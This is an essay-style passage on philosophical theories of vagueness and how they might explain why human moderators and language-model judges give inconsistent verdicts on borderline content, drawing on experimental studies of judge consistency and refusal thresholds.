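It is still hard to believe that our loose use of the word "explicit" singles out picture 612. Williams points out that ignorance alone doesn't explain this resistance, since we readily accept that one lottery ticket will win even though nobody knows in advance which one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the epistemicists' reply in terms of betting. Suppose you bet, for each picture from 0 to 999, that it is not the last non-explicit one. If you won all 1,000 bets, the series would never have become explicit. So you must have lost one, and you should give each picture some small chance of being the last. This argument works well against anyone who thinks there is no transition at all, and less well against someone who agrees that you must lose one bet but denies that there is a fact about which one.

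### True wherever you draw the line

Supervaluationists hold that our use of "explicit" rules out some ways of drawing the line but leaves many acceptable ones, called sharpenings, usually because speakers have never decided between them. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

Suppose there are just three sharpenings, on which pictures are explicit from picture 550, 600 or 650 onwards. Picture 700 is explicit because it is explicit on all three, and picture 500 isn't because it is explicit on none of them. Picture 620 is explicit on two of them but not the third, so "picture 620 is explicit" is neither true nor false. The small-step premise is false, because every sharpening has a step at which the pictures become explicit.

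Supervaluationists count "there is a last non-explicit picture" as true, although it isn't true of any particular picture that it is the last. Critics suspect a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the supervaluationist as asserting that there is a threshold and then adding, when pressed, that there isn't really a sharp one. Supervaluationists reply that the claim isn't alarming once we understand that nothing settles where the line is, because it means only that every acceptable way of drawing the line puts it somewhere. That explains why the sentence counts as true, but we ordinarily expect "there is" to mean that some particular thing fits the description.

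It is also unclear which sharpenings are acceptable. If 550 is the lowest acceptable starting point, then a single step separates a picture that is clearly not explicit from a borderline one, which is another implausibly sharp line. The usual answer is that "acceptable" is itself vague, but epistemicists can fairly say that this postpones the problem.

### Partly explicit

Degree theorists hold that a sentence can be partly true. Suppose, for simplicity, that "picture *n* is explicit" is true to degree *n*/1,000. The sentence is then completely false for picture 0, half true for picture 500 and completely true for picture 1,000.

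On one common rule, an "if" sentence falls short of full truth only by as much as its second part is less true than its first. "Picture 400 is not explicit" is true to degree 0.600, and "picture 401 is not explicit" to degree 0.599, so "if picture 400 is not explicit, then picture 401 isn't" is true to degree 0.999. The small-step premise is therefore almost true, which explains why we find it convincing. But each application can lower the conclusion's degree of truth by 0.001, so after 1,000 applications it may be 0.

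Critics object that degrees make the original problem worse, because they replace one implausibly sharp line with a whole series of them. There must now be a fact about whether picture 612 is explicit to degree 0.612 or 0.613. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers degree theorists the reply that a straight line is a bad model of a circle, but a polygon becomes a better one as we add straight sides. If the degrees are only a model, degree theorists don't have to claim that the third decimal place matches a fact about the picture.

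A second objection is that many degree theories make some apparent contradictions partly true. They give "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, and "not A" one minus the degree of A, so "picture 500 is explicit and not explicit" is half true. One solution is to define the degree of a sentence as the share of sharpenings that make it true. With the three sharpenings above, "picture 620 is explicit" is true to degree 2/3, but "picture 620 is explicit and not explicit" is true to degree 0, because no sharpening makes it true.

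### A line that moves

Everyone agrees that "explicit" covers more on a children's app than in a medical textbook. Contextualists go further, and hold that the line also moves with small changes in the judge's situation, such as which two pictures the judge is comparing. In Delia Graff Fara's version, a vague word marks a difference that is significant for our purposes. When we compare two neighbouring pictures, we mainly notice their similarity, so the line falls somewhere else in the series. This is why we can never find the pair of pictures that makes the small-step premise false, even though there is such a pair in every situation.

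Some evidence fits this picture. Diana Raffman and two psychologists had people classify colours that changed gradually from one category to another. For example, once people had switched from "blue" to "green", they tended to keep answering "green" when they went back through the series, even for shades they had just called "blue". In another experiment, Huang found that verdicts on a borderline item depended on whether it looked more like the clear cases or the clear non-cases shown beside it. Language models behave similarly when they judge posts in batches. But these results show only that verdicts change with context. An epistemicist can accept all of them and say that the neighbouring items bias the judge.

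The main difficulty for contextualists is that we can try to hold the situation fixed. Jason Stanley suggested running the argument as a single long sentence: if this picture isn't explicit, then that one isn't either, and then that one isn't either, and so on. The word "explicit" appears only once, so it seems that its meaning can't change along the way. Contextualists can reply that a vague word needn't work like "here" or "tomorrow", which pick out something different each time. It might keep one meaning and still apply to different things in different situations. This reply deals with Stanley's sentence, but not with sorites arguments that nobody ever considers, because if no one is looking at the pictures, no one's attention can change which of them count as explicit.

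### Yes on Monday, no on Tuesday

Suppose a judge sees picture 620 on both days and changes the verdict. An epistemicist would say that the judge was wrong on one of the days, though nobody can find out which, and that the correct verdict was a lucky guess. On this view, a judge who says yes both times knows no more than the first judge, and is either right twice or wrong twice.

A supervaluationist would say that neither verdict was true, so the judge had no warrant for either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who admits that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" must also admit that they don't know it is seaworthy. Likewise, a judge who admits that picture 620 is borderline doesn't know that it is explicit, and so has no warrant for calling it explicit, even if they repeat the verdict on Tuesday.

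A degree theorist would say that the judge had to round 0.62 to either 1 ("yes") or 0 ("no"). Both answers are inaccurate, but "no" is further from 0.62. The theory is useful here because it allows one unwarranted answer to be worse than another. At exactly 0.5, the two answers would be equally bad.

Contextualists can accept both verdicts if the judge's situation changed, for instance because Monday's other pictures were milder. Stewart Shapiro holds that competent speakers may judge a borderline case either way, so both answers would be permissible even if the situation had not changed.

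The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against this kind of freedom by comparing it with spelling. A professor who writes "judgment" doesn't become less confident on learning that "judgement" is also allowed. But someone who has called a picture explicit usually does become less confident on learning that it is a borderline case, which suggests that being borderline involves more than either verdict being allowed. The professor also expects students to use one spelling throughout an essay. Similarly, a site could accept either verdict on picture 620 and still object to different verdicts on two copies of it.

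All four theories are compatible with the same sequence of yes and no answers, so we can't use the judge's answers to choose between them. The theories also don't settle what to do when somebody has to decide. A court has to rule even when a case is borderline, so its judges have to go beyond their evidence, and irrelevant things such as the weather or the order of cases can then affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a lottery could remove these influences, with odds that reflect how close each case is to being a clear one. A language model that samples its answer already runs a lottery, but its odds won't necessarily reflect this.

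Hrafn Asgeirsson, a philosopher of law, distinguishes two questions a court might ask. A judge may be no better than anyone else at answering "Is this drunk driving?", but "Should this count as drunk driving?" may have a better answer, and someone who knows what the legislators wanted is well placed to give it. A moderation team is usually asking the second kind of question. A model that reverses its verdict could therefore be making a mistake about the purpose of the site's policy, even if the meaning of "explicit" allows both answers.

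### "Tall and not tall"

Theories of vagueness also make predictions about how people describe borderline cases when they have more choices than yes and no. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up, ranging from 5'4" to 6'6". The students marked four statements about each man as true or false, or said they couldn't tell. These were their answers for the man in the middle, who was 5'11":

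| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted the apparent contradiction "tall and not tall" than rejected it. Of the 34 who accepted it, 11 had marked both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" as false. Twenty-two of the 34 also agreed that he was neither.

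These answers count against the idea that people treat "tall" as having a hidden sharp line. An earlier study of Italian students, which Alxatib and Pelletier discuss, seemed to support that idea. In one trial, some students put the lowest height that makes a man tall at 178.3 cm on average, while others put the greatest height at which it is false to call him tall at 167.2 cm. The study's researchers suggested that the gap appears because people are unsure where the line is and answer cautiously. But cautious people should have chosen "can't tell" for the 5'11" man, and few did. They should also have rejected "tall and not tall", which is false wherever the line is. Epistemicism itself could still be true, since people can be wrong about how their own words work.

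Ordinary supervaluationism doesn't predict the answers either. On every sharpening, each man is either tall or not tall, so "both tall and not tall" and "neither tall nor not tall" are false of everyone. Alxatib and Pelletier propose that "tall" has a strong reading, tall on every sharpening, and a weak one, tall on at least one. Listeners prefer the more informative reading unless it makes the sentence absurd. When a man is borderline, they give "he is tall" the strong reading and reject it. "Tall and not tall" is impossible on the strong reading, so they switch to the weak one, which makes the sentence true of borderline men and no one else.

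In *Contradictions at the borders* (Ripley 2011), 149 students saw seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the circle closer to the square in each successive pair. They rated, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), sentences saying that the circle both was and wasn't near the square, or that it neither was nor wasn't. Agreement peaked somewhere between the farthest and nearest pairs. Most students gave at least one pair a 6 or 7, which seems high for a sentence that many degree theorists would consider at most half true. In *Acceptable Contradictions*, Alxatib, Pagin and Sauerland (2013) keep a theory close to the degree approach but change how "and" and "or" work.

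Ripley also tested shorter sentences such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square". "Near the square" appears only once in this sentence, so it can't pick out two different properties the way two uses of "you" can pick out two people. Ripley found the same pattern, which counts against contextualists who think vague words work like "you".

A later experiment with 148 people confirmed that "neither" is clearly more popular than "both" as a description of people and things in the middle of a range, such as someone of middling height. Participants accepted each description more often than plainly false ones, but hardly anyone accepted "both" while rejecting "neither".

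A moderator who has to answer yes or no can't say "neither", the description people seem to like best. An "unsure" button may not be a good substitute, since only 9% of the students said they couldn't tell whether the 5'11" man was tall, while 54% agreed that he was neither. A label such as "borderline" would probably be closer to what they meant, but like an "unsure" button, it might not make moderators more consistent.

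The wording of a forced question also affects the answers. In the study, 46% of the students said it was true that the man was tall, but 67% said it was false that he was not tall. If moderators treat "explicit" the same way, a site that asks "Is this image explicit?" could get a different result from one that asks "Is this image not explicit?", even with the same moderators and image.

### Combining many sharp verdicts

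Perhaps a site could combine many cutoffs for "harmful" instead of choosing one. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, study this idea with the mathematics of judgment aggregation, which was developed for committees and courts. They ask how to combine several perspectives, each of which gives a complete and consistent set of true-or-false verdicts, into one overall set. The mathematics is the same whether the perspectives are ways of making a vague word precise or the judgments of different moderators.

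Majority rule is the obvious method, and it can fail. Suppose a site removes comments that are both hostile and personal, and "Dude, are you stalking him? Kinda creepy." is a borderline case of each. Three ways of drawing the lines might give these verdicts:

| | Hostile? | Personal? | Hostile and personal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict on both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lenient on "personal" | Yes | No | No |
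| Lenient on "hostile" | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each perspective is consistent, but the majority finds the comment hostile, finds it personal, and denies that it is both.

List and colleagues prove that only supervaluationism meets five conditions at once. The method must work for every combination of perspectives, and whatever follows from true sentences must also be true. If the perspectives agree about everything, the result must match them. The result for each sentence must depend only on the perspectives' verdicts on that sentence. Every perspective must be able to affect the result in some situation. In the example, supervaluationism gives no verdict on any of the three questions, because the perspectives are never unanimous.

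A site that needs a yes or no can't use that result. But if every sentence has to be true or false, no method meets all five conditions. If we drop the requirement that every perspective matters, the only methods left are those in which one perspective determines everything, which List and colleagues call a dictatorship. They point out that epistemicism has this structure, since on that view one way of drawing the lines is correct and the others don't matter, though the theorem doesn't identify which one is correct.

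None of this proves either theory, because a philosopher can give up a different condition. The easiest to give up is probably the rule that each sentence has to be settled separately, since the trouble in the example comes from voting on connected questions as if they were unrelated. The site could vote only on "hostile" and "personal" and deduce the rest, and would then remove the comment. Or it could vote first on whether the comment is both, and then on whether it is hostile. It would then have to conclude that the comment isn't personal, and leave it up. Both procedures are consistent, but the order of the questions decides what happens to the comment.

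Another option is to require more than a simple majority. In the example, three claims can't all be true: that the comment is hostile, that it is personal, and that it isn't both. If each claim needs support from more than two-thirds of the perspectives, the site can't accept all three, because at least one perspective would then have to include all three and be inconsistent. The drawback is that some questions get no answer. If the comment is hostile on seven of ten perspectives, personal on seven and both on four, the site accepts that it is hostile and that it is personal, but reaches no verdict on whether it is both.

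Majority rule is safe when the perspectives differ only in where they draw the line on a single scale. If three moderators call the blurred pictures explicit from picture 550, 600 and 650 onwards, the majority will call them explicit from picture 600 onwards. The vote matches the middle moderator's verdicts, so it is inconsistent only if that moderator is. List and colleagues warn that we have no reason to expect such an ordering when several vague words are involved. Even a single word like "harmful" may lack one, since a moderator who is strict about offensive language can be lenient about hostile intentions.

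## Could a wavering verdict be an undecided value?

A judge who knows all the facts of a case may still waver because they haven't decided where to draw the line. The philosopher John MacFarlane has developed this idea into a theory that vagueness is this kind of indecision. If the theory is right, a moderator who wavers over the stalking comment may understand it fully but not have settled how hostile a comment must be to count as harmful.

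### Sorting apples

MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, imagines a new worker at an apple-sorting plant. Large apples go into one crate for the supermarket, and the rest go into another for juice. As the apples pass, the supervisor says "That's a large one" or "That one's a medium one", and the worker soon learns to sort them. From these remarks the worker learns how large an apple has to be to count as large in this plant. The worker can already see the apples' sizes, and the apples could even be lying on a millimetre grid. Accepting what the supervisor says means adopting a plan to use the word "large" as she does.

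A plan permits some actions and rules out others in situations that might arise. MacFarlane takes this notion from Allan Gibbard, who holds that "I ought to pack now" expresses a plan to pack rather than a belief about some fact. Most plans are incomplete. Someone can plan to go to Berlin without having chosen between the train and the bus. If they later choose the bus, they fill in the plan without changing their mind. In the same way, the worker can plan to call an apple large if it measures 84 mm or more without having decided what to call one of 78 mm. On MacFarlane's view, that makes the 78 mm apple a borderline case.

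*How to Resist Epistemicism* (MacFarlane, 2019) shows that a single sentence can restrict facts and plans together. Suppose the threshold for "large" could still be anywhere from 76 to 84 mm, and an unmeasured apple looks 83 to 85 mm across. In whole millimetres, that makes nine thresholds and three sizes, or 27 combinations. Calling the apple large rules out only one combination, an 83 mm apple with an 84 mm threshold. Every size and every threshold is still possible, but anyone who now measures the apple at 83 mm has to give up the 84 mm threshold. If everyone had known the apple's size from the start, the same sentence would have restricted only the plan.

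### The argument step by step

MacFarlane's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand an assertion, listeners have to recognise what the speaker is asking them to accept.
2. Speakers can use "large" with many different thresholds, even for the same group of apples, and they rarely have an exact one in mind.
3. So speakers and listeners usually have no shared way to identify one exact threshold.
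4. They understand each other anyway.
5. So calling an apple large doesn't place it above one particular threshold. It rules out some thresholds and leaves others open.
6. People treat the choice among the remaining thresholds as something to decide, not as a fact to discover.
7. So a borderline case is one that people's plans for using the word leave undecided.

As an example of the flexibility in step 2, suppose there are eleven apples on a table. "Give me the large one" gets you the biggest apple, "give me the four large ones" gets you the biggest four, and both are reasonable requests. MacFarlane argues that degrees of truth don't help, because people who can't agree on one exact line are even less likely to agree on an exact curve.

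*Indeterminacy as Indecision* (MacFarlane 2020) bases step 6 on how people talk. If we know Miguel's height and he is a borderline case of "tall", "we could count Miguel as tall" sounds natural and "Miguel might be tall" sounds odd. If we are comparing Miguel with a pole whose height is hard to judge, "Miguel might be taller than that pole" sounds fine and "we could count Miguel as taller than that pole" sounds odd. These are one philosopher's judgments, but they are consistent with Alxatib and Pelletier's finding that few students chose "can't tell" for the borderline man. The contrast seems weaker for "harmful", since a moderator who has read the whole thread can naturally say "I can't tell whether this comment is harmful."

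The argument is aimed mainly at epistemicism, the view that there is an exact threshold nobody can know. MacFarlane accepts some unknown boundaries. If the supervisor holds up an apple and calls it small, all smaller apples count as small too, and a worker who can't see exactly how big it is doesn't know where that boundary lies, but could find out by measuring the apple. MacFarlane rejects only boundaries that would stay hidden from someone who knew every apple's size and everything people had said and intended. Such a boundary couldn't help anyone communicate, so there is no reason to include it in a theory of meaning. Williams (2016), in a companion paper also titled *Vagueness as Indecision*, replies that this shows at most that hidden boundaries don't explain communication, and that they could still exist.

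*Underspecification and Communication* (Buchanan, 2024) challenges the idea that listeners have to identify one particular thing the speaker is asserting. For example, someone getting ready for a party says "Every beer is in the bucket." This could mean every beer they bought at the shop, every beer for the guests or every beer in the apartment. The speaker needn't have chosen one of these, and the listener can understand the remark without choosing one.

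MacFarlane hoped to solve this problem by letting assertions restrict plans, but Buchanan argues that the problem recurs. At a company rugby match, someone remarks that Richard looks tiny among the players, and a colleague answers that Richard is tall. The colleague could mean tall for an executive, tall for a consultant or tall for someone at this event. Each would restrict people's plans differently, and the listener has no way to know which one to adopt.

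Buchanan allows that MacFarlane may still be right about vagueness itself, but the objection weakens MacFarlane's argument. If people can understand each other without sharing one exact content, their failure to share an exact threshold doesn't show that there isn't one. His argument then depends mostly on the claim that people treat borderline cases as matters for decision. That claim also matters most for a moderator who works alone and isn't communicating with anyone. MacFarlane thinks private thought involves such decisions too. When someone who has resolved to pick only tall people for a team decides whether Richard counts as tall, they are partly deciding what kind of team they want.

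### Why one millimetre seems not to matter

If vagueness is indecision, the small-step premise of the sorites paradox is false, but there are usually good practical reasons not to draw a line between two neighbours. The supervisor could call an 84 mm apple large and then an 83 mm apple medium without misusing the word "large". In a plant that has to sort every apple, this might be a sensible way to show the worker exactly where the line is. More often, an exact line would be premature. A college that hopes to admit 90 to 100 students would be unwise to set a minimum score before reading the files, because it might admit too many or split a cluster of nearly equal applicants.

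MacFarlane explains why people accept one small step after another by comparing the steps to suggestions about a child's birthday party. Someone suggests getting at least 15 balloons, and you agree. Then they suggest at least 16. After agreeing to 15, you will find it hard to think of a reason to refuse, but if the suggestions continue, you will eventually have to refuse or end up with far too many balloons.

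On this account, vague words are useful because they let people plan before deciding exactly what the words cover. A group designing a filter can agree that children shouldn't see pornographic images, and that certain images aren't pornographic, while leaving the harder cases for later. But the finished filter has to give a verdict on every image, including the harder cases.

A moderator who says yes to the stalking comment on Monday and no on Tuesday needn't have been mistaken about the comment on either day. But the two verdicts express incompatible plans, so the site can't adopt both.

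### What does it mean to treat a comment as harmful?

MacFarlane's theory needs to explain what people plan to do when they plan to count something as large or harmful. Williams considers two explanations. We might treat a borderline case as we already treat clear ones, the way children playing a game treat a tree stump as a bear by hiding from it. Or the word might come with a script, a set of actions we can describe without using the word. In the apple plant, treating an apple as large means putting it in the supermarket crate. For a cook making meringues, treating egg whites as "just stiff" means adding the sugar. Williams doubts that many words have scripts outside such narrow settings, because people who love red things and people who hate them do very different things with them.

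Treatment can also be partial. You can put a pot of paint on the red shelf without calling it red, offer 95p for a reddish apple when you would pay a pound for a red one, or treat a stump as a bear only until the game ends. A site can hide a comment without penalising its author, show it to fewer people, or hide it only from children. A model that answers yes to "Is this comment harmful?" has treated the comment as harmful only in what it says, and might still help someone write a similar one.

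How we should judge these plans depends on what is at stake. The apple plant's plan is good if it serves the plant's purposes, and a paint shop can put an orange-red paint on either the orange or the red shelf, though not with the greens. In more serious cases, a local convention isn't enough. Williams imagines a criminal who splits into two people, in a country whose custom is to punish whichever of them the authorities catch first. Even if everyone follows the custom, we can still ask whether it is right, and someone might argue for punishing neither, both, or each of them partly. Moderation seems to include both sorts of cases, since a wrong verdict on a mild joke matters much less than one on a threat.

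One of Williams's examples resembles a model that samples its answers. Suppose someone plans to flip a coin and count apples as large above 15 cm if it lands heads, or above 20 cm if it lands tails. The plan covers every case but has no single threshold, and a 17 cm apple will count as large only on heads. MacFarlane assumes that a complete plan for "large" contains one threshold, and Williams asks why it must. Williams suggests the reason is that the apple either is large or isn't, so anyone who follows the coin is planning to get it wrong on one of the outcomes. That explanation would bring facts about what is really large back into a theory meant to do without them.

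The person with the coin has settled on a policy that produces varying verdicts, so they aren't undecided. MacFarlane draws a related distinction between indecision and indifference. Two shoppers might make the same toothpaste purchases even if one is undecided between two brands and the other is indifferent, having concluded that either will do.

### Is "harmful" like "large"?

Calling a comment harmful counts against it, while calling an apple large is usually neutral. In *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, Gamester (2025) examines words that carry a moral judgment, using an example from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter play in a park. It is permissible for him to look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether thirty seconds is permissible.

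Expressivists about morality hold that calling something wrong expresses a practical attitude, such as disapproval. Some of their best-known arguments start by observing that "wrong" seems to keep its meaning among people who apply it very differently. Two communities disagree if one calls eating meat wrong and the other doesn't, but workers at two apple-packing plants don't disagree just because "large" starts at 84 mm in one plant and 80 mm in the other.

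"Harmful" seems to lie between these. A children's app and a medical site can set different thresholds without disagreeing, much as two plants can. But two people who argue about whether gossip about strangers is harmful do seem to disagree, and pointing out that they follow different policies wouldn't end the argument. MacFarlane's theory can accommodate part of this, because it allows that there may be facts about which of two things is better even though people still have to decide how good something must be to count as good. Similarly, there could be facts about which of two comments does more harm, but people would still have to decide how much harm is too much.

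Gamester holds that to think a moral question has no determinate answer is to think that the facts, judged by the correct moral principles, don't support a verdict either way. This is different from not knowing the facts. If Batman can't tell whether the Joker's button is connected to explosives, he can't tell whether pressing it would be wrong, but the facts still determine whether it would be. In Darryl's case, learning more facts seems unlikely to help.

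Gamester then proposes a test in which reasonable people keep improving their moral views by their own standards. A question has a determinate answer if they would all reach the same verdict and keep it through any further improvement. It has none if they would never reach a lasting verdict, or if different people would reach different ones. Gamester leaves open who counts as reasonable, so we can't yet use the test to decide whether the stalking comment has a determinate answer.

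Still, the account requires more of an undecided judge than MacFarlane's apple example does. In that example, a worker who hasn't decided about a 78 mm apple can ask the supervisor or just pick a crate. But an undecided moderator may need to think harder about a comment, because there may be an answer they haven't reached. This could also be why "I can't tell whether this comment is harmful" sounds natural.

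### Four states behind the same wavering

Suppose a moderator who sees the stalking comment many times says yes about half the time. At least four different states could be responsible:

| State | Example | What would settle the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No value bears on the case | The moderator cares about nothing that counts for or against a remark like this | A reason to care |
| A value bears on it but fixes no line | The moderator wants to protect people from hostility but hasn't decided how much is too much | A threshold |
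| Two values conflict | The moderator wants to protect the person addressed, but also wants people to be free to object to stalking | A priority between the values |
| A settled line, applied unsteadily | The moderator has a firm standard but reads the comment's tone differently each time | A more careful reading |

On the missing-values reading, a value is missing whenever the moderator has no settled priority or standard that decides the case. This covers every state except the one in which the moderator applies a settled line inconsistently. In the ordinary sense, though, a value is missing only if nothing the moderator cares about bears on the comment. A moderator who hasn't drawn a line has the value but lacks a threshold, and one whose values conflict has both values but lacks a priority between them.

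MacFarlane's theory best describes cases where the line hasn't been drawn. Conflicts between values are different. Gamester notes that moral questions may lack determinate answers both because of small steps, like Darryl's extra seconds, and because competing values can't be weighed on a common scale. A stricter threshold for hostility wouldn't resolve a conflict between values, since the reason for leaving the comment up is that it might stop someone from stalking. The models that contradicted themselves on legal questions may have faced this kind of conflict, because they weighed the same arguments differently each time.

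Uncertainty and indecision can also occur together. Suppose you know that Miguel is 190 cm tall, but you haven't decided where between 185 and 195 cm "tall" begins. Your hesitation comes entirely from indecision. Now suppose that Miguel is equally likely to be 180 or 200 cm tall. The chance that he is tall is 50% wherever you draw the line between 185 and 195 cm, so your hesitation comes entirely from uncertainty about his height. A moderator can be both unsure whether the stalking comment is a joke and undecided about how rude a joke may be. You can't tell from the moderator's yes and no answers alone how much each contributes.

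### Does a language model have plans?

MacFarlane's theory is about people. Applying it to language models assumes that something in the model functions as a plan, guiding its verdicts across many cases while leaving some of them open. A model that always flags death threats and wavers only on mild remarks fits that description, but so does a crude filter that counts insults and adds a random number to the total, and nobody would call the filter undecided.

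MacFarlane sets a higher standard than this, because he requires the ability to deliberate about where to draw the line. A frog sorts things into food and non-food, but he denies that its thoughts are either vague or precise, because it lacks this ability. Language models can easily write "we could count this as harmful", but they learned to write from people who talk that way, so the sentence is only weak evidence that a model treats its own threshold as something to decide.

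People's decisions also normally last. Once the worker has accepted that an 84 mm apple is large, the plan applies to the next day's apples too. A model that receives the same comment in two separate runs usually has no record of its first verdict, so it can't fill in its plan between them. When it judges many posts in one prompt, it does have a record, and Xie and Alanwar found that earlier verdicts then influence later ones. The model might be filling in a plan, or it might only be imitating the pattern of its earlier verdicts.

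Explaining a model's wavering by its values also assumes that the model has values. A model that values protecting people from hostility should respond to hostility in other posts and other tasks, not only when someone asks it for a label. A model with no values would lack them in every case, including the many where its verdicts never change, so their absence couldn't explain why it wavers on the stalking comment in particular.

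The undecided plan might also belong to someone other than the model. If a site bans "harmful" comments without saying how hostile is too hostile, a model that applies the policy could waver on borderline comments even if it had no values of its own. The site's staff, like the supervisor at the apple plant, would then be the ones to decide.

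## How can a missing value be told apart from a noisy reading?

Asking a model the same question again can't separate the two readings of a reversal, because a moving threshold and a noisy estimate produce the same S-shaped curve of answers. The experimenter has to change something else. Researchers have asked models to rank cases as well as classify them, reworded the question, and spelled out the rule in more detail. Roughly, the two readings predict the following:

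| Test | No settled line (missing value) | A settled line, read noisily (miscalibration) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the cases | The ranking holds while the cutoff moves | Close neighbours in the ranking swap places |
| Reword the question | The wording decides the verdicts near the line | Rewording reverses about as many verdicts as a plain rerun |
| Make the rule more exact | Verdicts settle where the new rule draws the line | Reversals continue, because the model still misreads the cases |

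A model's verdict may also waver because the model has two conflicting values. Such a model should rank the cases one way on some runs and another way on others.

### Can the ranking hold while the line moves?

Suppose two posts have hostility scores of 5.8 and 6.2, and the threshold for the category is 6. If the threshold varies with a spread of 0.5, the model puts the milder post in the category 34% of the time and the harsher post 66% of the time. The figures are the same if the threshold stays at 6 and the model's estimate of each post varies instead. The two cases differ when the model is asked which post is more hostile. With exact estimates and a moving threshold, it always picks the harsher post, but with noisy estimates it picks the milder one about 29% of the time.

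We can also look at verdicts the model gives together. A model that applies one threshold to both posts might flag both, neither, or only the harsher one. A model with noisy estimates and a fixed threshold will flag only the milder post about 12% of the time.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, ran something close to this test. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests while varying the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Signal detection theory let them separate how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart from how ready it is to refuse:

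d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

The prompts mainly changed c. It averaged 0.30 when the prompt stressed refusing and 0.55 when it stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. More exact instructions also mainly changed c. When the researchers replaced a vague prompt with one that stated conditions and a default for doubtful cases, c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that could easily be chance. A model with those averages would go from refusing 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones to refusing 80% and 5.8%.

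This suggests that a model's cutoff is easier to move than its ability to discriminate, though GPT-6 Astra and the two other frontier models in the study were each tested on only about 30 requests. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) warns that a stricter prompt can move the threshold, blur the reading, or both, and that only a test designed for the purpose can show that the reading hasn't changed. An average can also hide changes in the ranking. When Xie and Alanwar had models judge posts in batches, overall discrimination barely changed even though many individual verdicts did.

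The moving cutoff doesn't necessarily mean that a value is missing, either. A model that defers to its operator should refuse more when the operator tells it to. Gupta and Tanwisuth's result shows that the cutoff depends on the instructions, but not whether it would stay the same if the instructions didn't change.

### When scores and comparisons conflict

If a model has one steady scale, it should prefer the answer it scores higher when it compares two answers directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tested this with models that judge chatbot answers. The models scored each answer from 1 to 5 and also compared answers in pairs. The two methods conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

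Those rates overstate how inconsistent the judges are. Wang and colleagues counted a conflict whenever two answers had equal scores but one of them won the comparison. With only five scores available, even a judge with a perfectly steady scale will produce such conflicts. For example, it would give a 4 to answers worth 3.8 and 4.2, but still prefer the second when comparing them.

The model's probabilities contain much of the lost detail. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave a 62% probability to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. The weighted average, 3.38, preserves the lean towards 4 that is lost by reporting a 3. Using these averages with a 100-point scale cut the conflict rate to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o. So some of the inconsistency came from how the judges reported their assessments, as the miscalibration reading would suggest, but most of it remained.

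Wang and colleagues also looked for inconsistent sets of comparisons within groups of five answers. They found at least one such set in 15.2% of groups judged by Llama 3.1 70B and 24.3% of groups judged by GPT-4o. In most of these sets, the judge called A and B equal and B and C equal, but preferred A to C or C to A.

That pattern can arise even when the judge has a consistent scale, so it doesn't show that one is missing. Suppose three answers are worth 7.0, 7.3 and 7.6, and the judge calls a tie whenever the gap is below 0.5. It will tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefer the third to the first. As in the sorites paradox, small differences that don't seem to matter add up to one that does. The method also produced some of the ties, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever a judge changed its pick after the two answers swapped places.

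### Circular rankings

A preference for A over B, B over C and C over A is harder to explain away. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for such circles in the verdicts of four models that compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When the models judged which summary was more coherent, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the possible triples were circular, depending on the model. Picking winners at random would have made 25% circular.

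Even so, between a third and a half of the articles had at least one circle, and for fluency one judge had circles in two-thirds of them. Gupta and Kumar say the low average conceals this inconsistency. Some of it is expected by chance, because eight summaries make 56 triples per article. If 0.8% of triples were circular and the circles fell at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one. Llama 3.1 70B, the judge with that rate, had circles in 33%. With the other judges the circles were more concentrated. They tended to occur where the summaries differed only subtly, and removing them didn't reliably bring the rankings closer to those of human raters. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the circles are sparse noise.

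Checking for circles also misses the most likely kind of noise, in which a judge with a clear ranking reverses two neighbours, because the result is another consistent ranking. A single reversal produces a circle only if at least one other item ranks between the two. A model could therefore swap a different pair of neighbours on every run without ever producing a circle, and a researcher would notice only by comparing rankings across runs.

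Presentation order may explain some circles. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only the triples in which all three of the judge's choices stayed the same when the two summaries were swapped, and at most 1.7% of these were circular. But this filter also removes many close calls, where we would expect circles even without order bias, so the low figure doesn't show that order bias caused the circles that were removed.

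### More than one ranking

Conflicting values would also produce circular preferences. Suppose a model has three rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and uses each a third of the time. Across runs, it will prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A, even though it is consistent within each run.

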